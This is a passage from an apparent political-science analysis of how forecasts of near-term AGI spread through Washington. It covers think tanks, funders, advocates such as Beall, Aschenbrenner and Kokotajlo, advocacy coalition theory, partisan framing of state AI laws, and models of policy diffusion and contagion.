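Jason Matheny connects much of the network. He was the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown centre where Toner works, and held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He then became chief executive of RAND. He also once sat on Horizon's advisory board, and two of Horizon's senior people had worked at CSET. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

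The newspaper obtained documents showing that Matheny, while at the White House, recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month, so the public ultimately paid for his work, which matters for the argument about donors.

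Buchanan helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China, and the news outlet Semafor called him one of their "key architects". The case fits the theory well. A think tank had spent several years building up analysis and training people. When an administration that wanted to compete with China took office, the centre's founding director was part of it and could bring in a colleague. But the first controls were not based on a published forecast of AGI. Even if Buchanan already held the short timeline he endorsed in 2025, he could have persuaded colleagues to support them without mentioning AGI.

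RAND's claim to influence is harder to assess. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" both new export limits and an important executive action that the White House was about to take. Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of that month, so Matheny evidently knew it was coming. However, the head of a think tank has an incentive to tell his staff that their work matters, and "informed" could mean anything from a clause that RAND drafted to a briefing that an official skimmed. Checking the claim would require comparing RAND's papers with the text of the order. If they matched word for word, RAND would have been an important source for the government's rules on dangerous models, but not for a belief about when AGI would arrive, because the order contained no such date.

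CSET's clearest contribution on AGI timelines is Toner's testimony, because Blumenthal's use of her ranges is about as strong evidence of her influence as a researcher can hope for. But her years on OpenAI's board had put her in a better position to know what people inside the companies expected than any research at Georgetown could have. If she was acting as a policy entrepreneur that day, it was for her proposals on audits and whistleblowers.

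### Three documents that cost much less

The dates themselves spread mainly through documents, produced by small groups or by one person.

| Document | Writers and funding | Date for AGI | What the writers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI's action plan, March 2024 | A small company, on a $250,000 State Department contract | Relays laboratories' statements that AGI could come within about five years | Legal limits on training powerful models, and a new agency |
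| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, who published it himself | 2027 "strikingly plausible" | Much tighter security at laboratories and a government AGI project |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at a non-profit | 2027, within the scenario | To show how a race could go wrong, without a legislative programme |

The State Department commissioned the Gladstone plan in November 2022, the month in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, so somebody there was worried before most of Washington was. Gladstone's staff spoke to more than 200 people in government, industry and research. Press coverage emphasised the official commission, but the plan carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views, and the contract shows only that the department wanted to hear the argument. The plan acknowledged that strict rules could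 do harm if progress turned out slower than expected. The government did not adopt the plan's main proposal, which was to outlaw training runs above a set amount of computing power.

Aschenbrenner made a forecast in his own name. He argued that computing power and better algorithms had taken language models from the level of a preschool child to that of a bright secondary-school pupil in four years, and that a similar jump by 2027 could produce systems able to do an AI researcher's job. He combined this with a warning about China and predicted that the US government would take charge of an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. This framing was skilful because it tied an unfamiliar forecast to a concern security officials already had. Aschenbrenner also founded an investment firm based on the same view, so he stood to profit if he was right. That gave investors a reason to discount his essay as a sales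 pitch, though putting money on the forecast is also some evidence that he believed it.

Five months after the essay appeared, the US-China commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The resemblance is striking, and the commissioners may well have taken the idea from him, but many Americans invoke the Manhattan Project when they want the government to build something enormous. Dick Durbin had already used the comparison in September to make a different point. A citation, an early draft or a commissioner's recollection would be better evidence of his influence.

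By June 2025 a member of Congress had also used the Manhattan Project metaphor to defend tax credits for clean energy. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that America should pursue AI dominance with the "fierce urgency" of the Manhattan Project. He described a race for superintelligence whose winner would set the rules for everyone else, then argued that Congress should not repeal the credits because AI needs electricity.

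Kokotajlo fits Kingdon's idea of an investment better than Aschenbrenner does. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' vested shares. He and his colleagues then wrote their forecast as a month-by-month story, with technical supplements for readers who wanted to check the reasoning. Vice President Vance had read the forecast within seven weeks of publication. No other document in this record is linked so directly to such a senior official.

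### Mark Beall's two speeches

Mark Beall was at the Pentagon in 2018 and helped launch its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He later co-founded Gladstone AI and worked on its plan for the State Department. By 2025 he was president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In Mintrom's terms, a career like this gives a witness credibility, because someone who has served in the Pentagon is hard to dismiss as an outsider.

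On 31 May 2025 Beall told technologists who had come to Washington that the country had perhaps three years, or 1,000 days, before it reached the point of no return (Beall, 2025, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*). He distinguished the familiar competition with China for economic and military power, which he said America had to win, from a race towards AGI or superintelligence, in which humanity as a whole was running out of time. He said that nobody could win an AGI race with China, only survive it, and that the United States would probably need a grand bargain with Beijing. He also wanted the government to prepare options as drastic as nationalisation.

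Less than four weeks later, he made a similar case to the House Select Committee. He again distinguished two races, organised his advice under the same three verbs, "protect, promote, and prepare", and retold the story of spotting a book on machine learning behind Xi Jinping during a New Year's speech. But he told the committee that nobody knew when AGI might arrive, and his opening statement mentioned neither the 1,000 days nor nationalisation. Instead of a grand bargain, he suggested considering a "narrow dialogue" with China if very powerful and uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

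Beall gave his date to people who probably already partly agreed with it, and gave Congress a more cautious version. Mintrom counts this as a skill, called engaging multiple audiences. The two versions are consistent, since a person can think three years plausible and still say that nobody knows. But they show a problem with using hearings to trace a belief. If other advocates were also more cautious in front of Congress, the transcripts suggest longer timelines than those advocates were discussing elsewhere.

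Beall told the committee that stopping Chinese firms from getting advanced chips was "perhaps one of the most critical" national security issues of the time. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, later told Beall that he had called "this" the most important national security challenge of our time. Johnson left out "perhaps" and "one of", much as "some" was missing from Blumenthal's version of Toner's range. Johnson said that anyone who felt no urgency wasn't paying attention, and then asked whether putting too much weight on safety would slow America down. Beall had asked for urgency on both races, but Johnson's questions were mostly about one of them.

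### The argument over money

Critics of the network have described the harm in different ways. Lazzaro quotes Politico as reporting that critics feared attention to long-term risks would divert Congress from "more immediate rules" restraining technology companies. Lazzaro herself saw Silicon Valley trying to sway officials quietly from the inside.

The press reports led Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, to open an investigation in July 2024. He wrote to four agencies, and his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cited Politico's article of the previous October. He wanted details of anyone the agencies had brought in through the personnel act to carry out Biden's order, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*,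 he observed that the government had finished more than 100 tasks under the order after hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and asked who had done the work. He cited a March 2024 report that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the defence and commerce departments. He concluded that large AI companies were pursuing an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the administration. The charge was hard to verify or rebut because agencies did not have to report such appointments to the government's personnel office.

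One set of critics thought the fellows would leave the companies too free, while Cruz thought they were producing too much regulation. Both could be right if the rules burdened small competitors and spared the largest firms, but showing that would require evidence about particular rules. Cruz also grouped Moskovitz's fellows with associates of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who worked in a White House office dealing with discrimination by algorithms. People who worry about discrimination and people who worry about extinction have often competed for attention, so a single agenda is unlikely to explain both groups.

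The most specific accusation concerns Anthropic. Moskovitz was a major investor in its $124 million first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. In 2025 Anthropic urged President Trump to keep the chip controls that Buchanan had helped to design. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considers it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic shares, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of such conflicts.

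Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology and that its donors and fellows span the political spectrum. A source close to it told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

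These replies answer the claim that donors gave orders, for which nobody has produced evidence, but they are weaker against the Examiner's other, subtler point that donors tend to support people who already agree with them. Donors can change a debate without giving instructions, by paying for more of these people to be in Washington. Repetition strengthens the effect, because a congressional aide might hear a warning from a Horizon fellow, read it in a CSET paper and again in a RAND study, and mistake these for three independent judgments. The warning could still be true, but the aide should give less weight to having heard it three times.

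Funding is a poor explanation for short timelines, though. The largest known sums went to CSET and Horizon, whose traceable work was mostly about chips, biological dangers and technical staffing. The explicit dates for AGI came from current and former AI company employees and from documents that cost little to produce.

### The years before 2023

Most of the network was in place before officials began talking about AGI. CSET opened in 2019, and Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House within three years. Yet warnings about advanced AI barely appear in the federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 that Schiff examined, and short timelines left little visible trace in Washington until 2023. Money, research and well-placed friends therefore seem not to have been enough on their own to bring the idea to Washington.

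In his May talk, Beall gave one explanation for why the network was quiet about AGI before 2023. Until recently, he said, many people, including some in his audience, had avoided raising AGI with Washington because they thought it dangerous to discuss there at all. They considered it an "info hazard", meaning knowledge that does harm by spreading, because officials who understood what AGI could do might hurry to build it. Beall called this choice unfortunate and blamed it for the number of people in Washington who still discounted the possibility that AGI could come soon.

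He may be generalising from the people he knew, but the fear he describes had some basis. The US-China commission later responded to AGI as they had feared, by proposing to race for it. The chip controls also suggest that, before 2023, the network could get results when its proposals suited the administration.

If Beall's explanation is right, the entrepreneurs' decision to start talking could help explain why officials heard about AGI when they did. But ChatGPT probably prompted much of that decision, since there is little point in guarding an idea that millions of people are discussing. Horizon's funding also grew in 2023, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of more money from that of more willingness to talk.

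Without these policy entrepreneurs, senators would still have called Sam Altman to testify after ChatGPT, and probably Bengio and Russell, who were eminent enough not to need a foundation's introduction. Jack Clark would still have given his forecast as a company executive, so Congress would have heard about short timelines anyway. It's harder to imagine Vance discussing the danger of a runaway race in the same terms if Kokotajlo and his colleagues had never written *AI 2027*. But effort alone didn't guarantee success, even when a policy window was wide open. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute put its reputation behind a call for a six-month pause. The call got enormous publicity but didn't lead to a pause.

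The Pentagon's AI steering committee may be the entrepreneurs' most lasting achievement. In May 2025, Beall asked for early warning of foreign AGI programmes and for plans to respond to them, and by the end of the year Congress had ordered the department to prepare for AGI. This timing is weak evidence of his influence, since almost anyone worried about AGI might have proposed a committee. Early drafts of the bill, or a staff member's account of who first suggested the committee, would be much stronger evidence.

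## Advocacy coalitions: one forecast used by opposing camps

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo both described how AI could be doing the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, while Kokotajlo warned of how a race could go wrong. Research on policy entrepreneurs helps explain how each man got a hearing, but not why people with the same forecast end up with different allies.

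Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published the advocacy coalition framework, a theory about political allies, in 1988 to explain disputes that involve conflicting goals, contested technical questions and several levels of government. *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier 2007) includes a revised version by Sabatier and Christopher Weible.

### Subsystems, beliefs and coalitions

The framework assumes that policy is so complicated that people have to specialise to have any influence. The specialists on one subject in one territory, such as water policy in California, make up a policy subsystem, which includes legislators, officials, lobbyists and researchers. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) count anyone who tries to influence the subsystem, even members of the media. By that definition, Ezra Klein and Ross Douthat arguably took part in AI policy when they questioned Buchanan and Vance.

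Each participant has beliefs at three levels:

| Layer | What it covers | Example from AI policy | How easily it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Human nature, liberty and equality, government and markets in general | Government should leave business alone | Hardly at all, since most of it comes from childhood |
| Policy core | Basic positions on a whole policy field, including how serious its problems are | Companies should need permission to build the most powerful AI | Slowly, and usually after a shock |
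| Secondary | Particular rules and budgets, or a problem in one place | A testing body needs a larger budget | More easily, as evidence comes in |

People who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their work form an advocacy coalition. They might draw up a joint plan or just watch their allies and act to complement them. A subsystem usually has two to five coalitions. Sabatier and Weible suspect that the strongest bond is a shared answer to one big question that has long divided the field, such as whether to allow oil drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge.

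Advocacy coalition theorists expect coalitions to last because of how people handle information. Participants accept evidence that fits their beliefs and tend to screen out the rest. They also feel losses more keenly than gains, so they remember their defeats. The result is a "devil shift", in which people overestimate their opponents' power and wickedness and stick closer to their allies. Ted Cruz may have shown a mild form of this in 2024, when he attributed a single anti-competitive agenda to two groups of AI advisers with quite different concerns.

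Researchers therefore need to follow a subsystem for a decade or more to see a major change, which can come about in four ways. One is an outside shock that redistributes power, as the Iranian revolution of 1979 did in American car pollution policy through an oil embargo and Ronald Reagan's election. The change of president in January 2025 was such a shock for AI policy. Rivalry with China, which Kalish blames for sidelining the safety community, also comes largely from outside the field.

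Change can also start with a disaster inside the subsystem, such as an oil spill, which encourages the weaker coalition and makes the dominant one doubt its own policies. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 fits this description. Learning from evidence is slower. It can take ten years or more and mostly affects secondary beliefs.

Finally, coalitions that have fought for years may negotiate, as developers and conservationists did at Lake Tahoe in the 1980s. This requires a stalemate that every side finds intolerable and talks that include every significant group. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't qualify, because its signatories were the president and six companies.

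In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Dowding considers most of the theory's hypotheses relatively trivial and finds little empirical confirmation of them. He has a point about the claim that allies share basic beliefs, since researchers use shared beliefs to identify allies. The claim about layers of belief is easier to prove wrong and more useful, because it implies that evidence will change some beliefs but not others.

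### Is AI policy old enough?

Sabatier and Weible call a subsystem mature when its members have long seen themselves as a community of experts, and when agencies, interest groups and research institutes have long had units devoted to the subject. They give no minimum age, but they considered water policy for California's Putah Creek still in transition because its interest groups and researchers had been at work for only five to eight years. AI policy in Washington is about as old. CSET opened in 2019, and the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute dates from 2023.

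AGI policy is even newer and hardly counts as a separate subsystem. When Sabatier and a colleague treated car pollution as distinct from air pollution in general, they could cite its own title in the Clean Air Act, large dedicated offices in federal and state agencies, and its own lobbyists and researchers. By October 2026, AGI had one Pentagon committee and a presidential "force" that was three days old. Most people who worked on AGI also worked on other AI questions.

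Age alone doesn't determine whether a policy subsystem is mature. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann et al., 2025) treats maturity as a matter of degree and looks for three signs that a subsystem is nascent: an issue or a way of framing it is new to the agenda, few or no policies deal with it, and nobody has settled which level of government is responsible. AI policy in Washington still clearly shows the last sign. According to *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026), published by the conservative news site the Daily Signal, the White House was asking Congress on 20 March 2026 for one national standard in place of "fifty discordant ones".

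Ingold and colleagues expect beliefs in a young policy subsystem to be fluid and not very coherent. People who agree on basics may disagree about instruments, and they may work together because of mutual trust or a shared opponent. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by AI and called for regulation. A year later he was co-chairing a House task force on AI and wanted to know what specific harm a new law would stop. Two years after proposing a licensing agency, Sam Altman called mandatory approval "disastrous". Both men may have had good reasons to shift, but their positions were not the decade-long commitments that the framework describes.

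Nobody can yet say whether coalitions in AI policy are stable. Short timelines for human-level AI entered the congressional record in July 2023. A ten-year study starting then would end in 2033, by which time most of the forecasts will have come true or failed.

### Which layer a date belongs to

A timeline appears to be a secondary belief, because people can revise the estimate without changing what they value. The *AI 2027* group moved its dates later and then earlier again as METR's measurements came in, and it kept giving policy advice throughout.

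Evidence also suggests that disputes about AI risk stem more from different expectations than from different values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compares about 7,500 pairs of contradictory conclusions about existential risk and looks for the disagreements at the root of each. On average, 40% of these root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

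A senator with a voting record to defend may be less open to evidence than a scientist on a three-hour podcast. Still, if two people want the same thing but disagree because their forecasts differ, new data could in principle bring them together.

The framework also supports the opposing argument. Sabatier and Weible put beliefs about the seriousness and causes of problems "in the subsystem as a whole" in the policy core because of their scope, even though these are partly questions of fact. They expect people to change their minds more readily about what pollutes the air in Los Angeles than about what pollutes it nationwide, because the narrower belief takes less evidence to shift and fewer other people have to agree. A belief about when AGI will arrive covers the entire field, from jobs and weapons to chips and electricity.

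For some advocates, the forecast also determines nearly every other policy choice. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) concludes that if AGI is imminent and the first country to build it gains a permanent advantage, the United States should build data centres as fast as possible, hoard advanced chips, try to hold back China's programme, and be ready to cut or cancel a new fighter aircraft and a new attack submarine to pay for these measures. Someone who holds that view and then decides AGI is forty years away has to rethink the whole defence budget.

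Both arguments are right, but about different beliefs. "AGI will arrive in 2028" is a secondary belief, and an advocate can change the date to 2031 with little consequence beyond embarrassment. "AGI is close enough that the government must plan around it now" is a policy core belief for anyone whose other positions depend on it. Evidence should therefore change people's dates fairly often but rarely change their minds about whether the government must plan now. An official who wanted chip controls anyway and cites AGI in support can easily drop both beliefs, because neither is a core belief for him.

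*The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (Rinehart, 2024) suggests that even committed advocates may base their advocacy on something other than a date for AGI. Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, had about a dozen meetings with people loosely connected to the AI safety movement. Most of them gave very concrete dates for AGI, but nearly all said existential risk motivated them, and they disagreed strongly about what an early or late date implied for that risk. They told similar stories of working on or near AI, seeing what it could do, learning about existential risk and coming to want guardrails.

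He also writes that most of them thought forecasters were underestimating how long AGI would take. The forecasting site Metaculus put it in May 2033 at the time, so if he is right, these supposed alarmists expected AGI later than the public forecast. A dozen conversations, reported by someone who disagrees with the people he met, are limited evidence. But they are consistent with a group whose policy core belief is that advanced AI could kill everyone, and whose timelines mainly affect its members' sense of urgency.

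### Who wants what

Three camps in Washington accept short timelines, and three reject them or don't consider them important.

| Camp | AGI within ten years? | What it wants from government | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Likely enough to act on | Legal limits on the most powerful systems | Gladstone AI's action plan |
| Race | Yes | A national effort to reach AGI before China | Aschenbrenner |
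| Both | Quite possibly | Victory over China in ordinary AI, and protection against uncontrolled AGI | Mark Beall |
| Sceptics | No | No bets on AGI | Gary Marcus |
| Present-harm critics | The wrong question | Protection from bias, surveillance and exploitation | Distributed AI Research Institute |
| Gradual adoption | Probably not | Steady spread of AI through the economy and the armed forces | Many specialists on China |

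The boundaries between these camps are loose. Beall co-founded Gladstone and worked on its plan before he began telling audiences about two races, so he has either been in two of the camps or always belonged to the combined one.

People can form alliances without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, and the camps that accept short timelines often have less in common with each other than with people who reject them. At the Senate hearing of May 2023, Altman and Marcus both called for regulation, though Marcus thought AGI might be fifty years away. Chip controls attract both people who fear a runaway race and people who fear the Chinese army, and the offices of Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, worked together on letters about Nvidia and China. This is what one would expect if coalitions form around policy core beliefs.

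### Maps that put the same people in different places

Several writers have mapped the debate. A Maastricht University conference paper co-written by Müller-Perron (2025) applies the framework most directly. It identifies two coalitions in AI policy under President Biden: "innovation regulationists", who wanted as little regulation as possible, and "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. The first group largely prevailed, which the paper offers as an explanation for the lack of binding federal rules.

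Webster instead sorts people by when they expect AGI. His sprinters, who think it is imminent, include Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Ben Buchanan. His marathoners expect AI to transform one industry after another without producing AGI by 2030, or possibly ever. He considers them the dominant camp among experts in both America and China, and names China specialists such as Elsa Kania and Jordan Schneider. His sceptics, including Marcus and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all. Marathoners would fund the application of existing models, expand the electricity grid and work with India, while sceptics would buy ships and missiles. Webster recommends the marathoners' strategy for now because it is the easiest of the three to speed up or slow down.

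*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sorts groups by how they view risk and examines one manifesto from each of three groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on existential risk, wants an international effort to halt or strictly regulate the development of superintelligence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks technology can solve any material problem and treats regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants technology to serve marginalised communities and people to be able to refuse harmful systems, even ones that work.

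The maps differ most in where they place Marcus and Amodei. Webster places Marcus among people who worry mainly about wasted money, but on the Maastricht map he would presumably belong with those who want stricter controls. Webster groups Amodei with Altman and Musk as sprinters, although Amodei wants outside safeguards that many of the other sprinters would resist. On the map of risks, Amodei falls somewhere between the existential-risk group and Andreessen, and he might object to either label.

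Webster infers what people want from when they expect AGI, which may be a mistake. He has no camp for someone who thinks AGI is three years away and wants to stop it. His sceptics also exclude the critics of AI's present harms, who would want regulation whatever the date. Oldenburg and Papyshev leave out the marathoners, who expect gradual change, perhaps because such people seldom write manifestos.

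The Maastricht paper is more justified in calling the two sides coalitions, because it examines how each side used its resources as well as what its members believed. But two coalitions may be too few. In a study of California marine reserves, Weible found that commercial and recreational fishers both opposed the reserves but disagreed about the causes of the problem, so they formed separate groups within one coalition. Supporters of AI rules may be similarly divided between those concerned about discrimination and those concerned about extinction.

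Rinehart divides the debate by fault lines instead of camps: the gap between Washington's legal culture and San Francisco's technical one, the timing of AGI, the meaning of existential risk, and whether governments should "get ahead of" a technology before its effects are clear. A person can be on either side of each. This describes individuals better than any set of camps, but it can't show who works with whom, which researchers would need records of meetings, joint letters and shared staff to establish.

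### Before there were party lines

Republicans and Democrats did not start out on opposite sides. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four AI laws that states had passed since 2019. They emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 replied, or about 2%. Republicans were somewhat over-represented, and people with no interest in AI had little reason to reply.

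Among those who did, 65% wanted to start regulating AI now, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would be easy enough to deal with, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose major concern. They disagreed about method, with formal government regulation appealing to 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. The widest gaps were over particular uses. For example, 65% of Democrats thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29% of Republicans.

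The case studies show how much framing mattered. In 2019 an Idaho Republican, Greg Chaney, proposed requiring that software for assessing defendants before trial be free of bias. Opponents denied that the software was biased. Chaney and his supporters then dropped the requirement, argued for transparency instead, and won unanimous support in the Republican-dominated legislature. They had help from a bail insurers' trade association, whose members stood to lose business if the software led courts to release more people without bail.

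In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI in job interviews. But two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, but some of the Republicans who had opposed it supported a bill restricting facial recognition the next year. Six academics testified for the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses testified against it.

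Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI became partisan when advocates tied it to an old dispute, such as the one over racial justice, proposed strong rules, relied on witnesses one party distrusted, or placed it in a policy field already divided by party. Skilled advocates could avoid this by "subsystem shopping", or attaching a new issue to the policy field where it will pass most easily. Some of the bipartisan agreement was shallow. Democrats may have accepted a weak rule as a first step, and Republicans may have accepted it to head off a stronger one.

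Although the findings come from state legislatures and none of the four laws concerned AGI, they help explain why AGI timelines were not associated with either party when they reached Washington. A machine smarter than every human is a new problem, so members of Congress had no past votes from which to tell which side their party was on. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, both expressed alarm at the same hearing.

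Section 1535 looks like successful subsystem shopping. Its sponsors put an AGI committee in the annual defence bill, where preparing for unlikely threats is normal, and asked only for studies and a report. This may be another shallow agreement. Members who want to slow AGI down and members who want to build it first can both vote for a study, but they would probably disagree about what to do with the results.

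### Harder lines and larger budgets

Jacobson and colleagues argue that openings for cooperation have become fewer since 2022. Surveys show growing differences between the parties' supporters. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2025, three months before he discussed *AI 2027* with Douthat, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. Koçak and colleagues worry that disputes that now depend on forecasts could become disputes about identity. In Sabatier's terms, a secondary belief would then have become a core belief, which evidence affects much less.

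The best-funded fight of early 2026, however, was partly among conservatives. When the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override conflicting state laws, groups formed or mobilised to influence it. Mitchell reported their stated budgets in April. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), had $100 million and an advocacy arm, Build American AI, to press for a single national framework. Innovation Council Action, backed by President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, planned to spend another $100 million opposing AI regulation. On the other side, Alliance for a Better Future was putting at least $10 million into protecting children online and had already held 15 meetings on Capitol Hill.

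The groups announced these figures themselves and had reason to exaggerate them. If they are roughly accurate, the two groups that favoured light regulation had about twenty times as much money as the one campaigning for child protection. Its chief executive, Janet Vestal Kelly, conceded that technology companies had more lobbyists but said "we have leverage". She could point to a poll in which more than 80% of likely voters supported government guardrails on AI, and to two recent jury verdicts against Meta over harm to young people. Her potential allies included the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley.

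Money and permanent staff help turn a loose camp into a coalition, so AI policy was becoming more like the mature subsystems that Sabatier studied. It may also have been heading for a negotiated settlement. The industry side disliked the growing number of state laws, the child-safety side disliked the lack of federal protection, and Nathan Leamer of Build American AI said that adding protections for children was the only way to get the other side to accept a national standard. Nobody in Mitchell's report bases an argument on when AGI will arrive. Companies that want one set of rules instead of fifty, and parents who want age checks on chatbots, would want them just as much if AGI were due in 2060.

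## Diffusion, direct learning and company interest: the simpler explanations

Officials might have come to expect AGI soon even if nobody had organised to persuade them. They could have picked up the idea from other governments or each other, drawn their own conclusions from watching AI improve, or believed companies that had something to sell. If one of these explanations fits the dates, the more elaborate theories have less to explain.

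### How governments copy each other

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's decisions depend on what other governments have done. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested four ways this can happen, using the antismoking laws of the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. A city learns when its officials see that a policy has worked elsewhere. It competes when they worry about losing business, for example to restaurants in the next town that still allow smoking. It imitates when they copy another city because they want to be like it. It is coerced when a more powerful government puts pressure on it, as the federal government did to states when it threatened to withhold highway money unless they raised their drinking ages.

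Shipan and Volden found evidence of all four diffusion mechanisms. The effects of imitation faded sooner than those of the others, and small cities imitated more and learned less than large ones.

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) apply similar categories to countries in *Introduction*, which opens a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy. To show learning, a researcher should find measurable success in one country before others follow. To show coercion, the researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, establish that they wanted the policy, and find the channel they used.

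The AI safety institutes are the clearest case of diffusion between governments. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports that the first appeared in Britain and the United States in November 2023, and that governments pledged more at a summit in Seoul six months later, including in Japan, France, Canada and South Korea. Six months is too short to find out whether an institute works, so the later governments were probably imitating the first two or coordinating with them. But a country can want an institute to test AI models without expecting AGI soon, so the spread of institutes is weak evidence that belief in short timelines spread too. Coercion doesn't explain much either, since it is hard to think of a government that could have forced the United States to believe in AGI.

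Competition looks more promising because American officials talk about China so much. It can explain why they cared about a date for AGI once they had heard one, but they must have got the date from somewhere else. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz was already describing AI as a race with China in the autumn of 2016, but short timelines only reached Congress years later.

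The same mechanisms can work between people inside one government. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, recalls in NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* that he first realised how important AI was in 2023, when Nancy Pelosi called it the most important issue Congress would face. He was responding to who said it at least as much as to any evidence, so this is closer to imitation than to learning.

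*Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) describes imitation as a response to what seems appropriate, which may matter for an idea that many people in Washington had dismissed as hype. A junior official risks less by mentioning AGI after the vice president has discussed *AI 2027* in the New York Times. Simmons and colleagues also warn about herding, in which people follow a few leaders and suppress what they know. An official who doubts a forecast may keep quiet because everyone else seems convinced.

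### Contagion and common shocks

A belief that passes from person to person spreads fastest when there are plenty of believers to pass it on and plenty of people left to convert. The simplest formula for this is

dm/dt = βm(1 − m)

where m is the share of officials who hold the belief, t is time, and β measures how readily they persuade each other. Suppose that 2% of officials hold the belief at first and that β is 1 a year. (Both numbers are invented for illustration.) The share reaches about 5% after one year, 13% after two and 29% after three, and it passes 50% after about 3.9 years. On a graph this makes an S-shaped curve, like the ones Simmons and colleagues found for privatisation, open financial markets and democracy in the 1980s and 1990s.

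After a common shock, everyone gets the same news at once, so the number of new believers doesn't depend on how many there were before. The share of believers might jump from 2% to 20% in a month and then stay there. Governments or officials who change their minds at the same time may therefore have done so independently. Simmons and colleagues treat independent decisions as the explanation that any theory of diffusion has to outperform.

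Telling the two apart would require a yearly count of the members of Congress who spoke of AGI as near, but the available counts measure other things. Stanford HAI counted mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries, which rose by 21.3%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. Mentions had grown more than ninefold since 2016, or about 32% a year on average, so growth in 2024 was slower than average. But most legislators who mention AI are not talking about AGI, and the count covers 75 countries rather than the United States alone.

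A post called *What Washington Says About AGI* comes closer. Its writer used Anthropic's Claude to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress, and an OpenAI model to score how seriously each member took AGI. Roughly 20 members scored highly, with no obvious difference between the parties. For 151 members, the search found no substantial quotations about AI. The writer calls the scores noisy, and a member can take AGI seriously without thinking it is close.

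The post also covers only one moment, apparently the winter of 2025–26. Twenty members is just under 4% of Congress. If one member held the belief when ChatGPT came out, the formula with β at 1 would give about 19 believers three years later. An event that convinced twenty members in one week would give about the same total, so a single count isn't enough to tell contagion from a shock.

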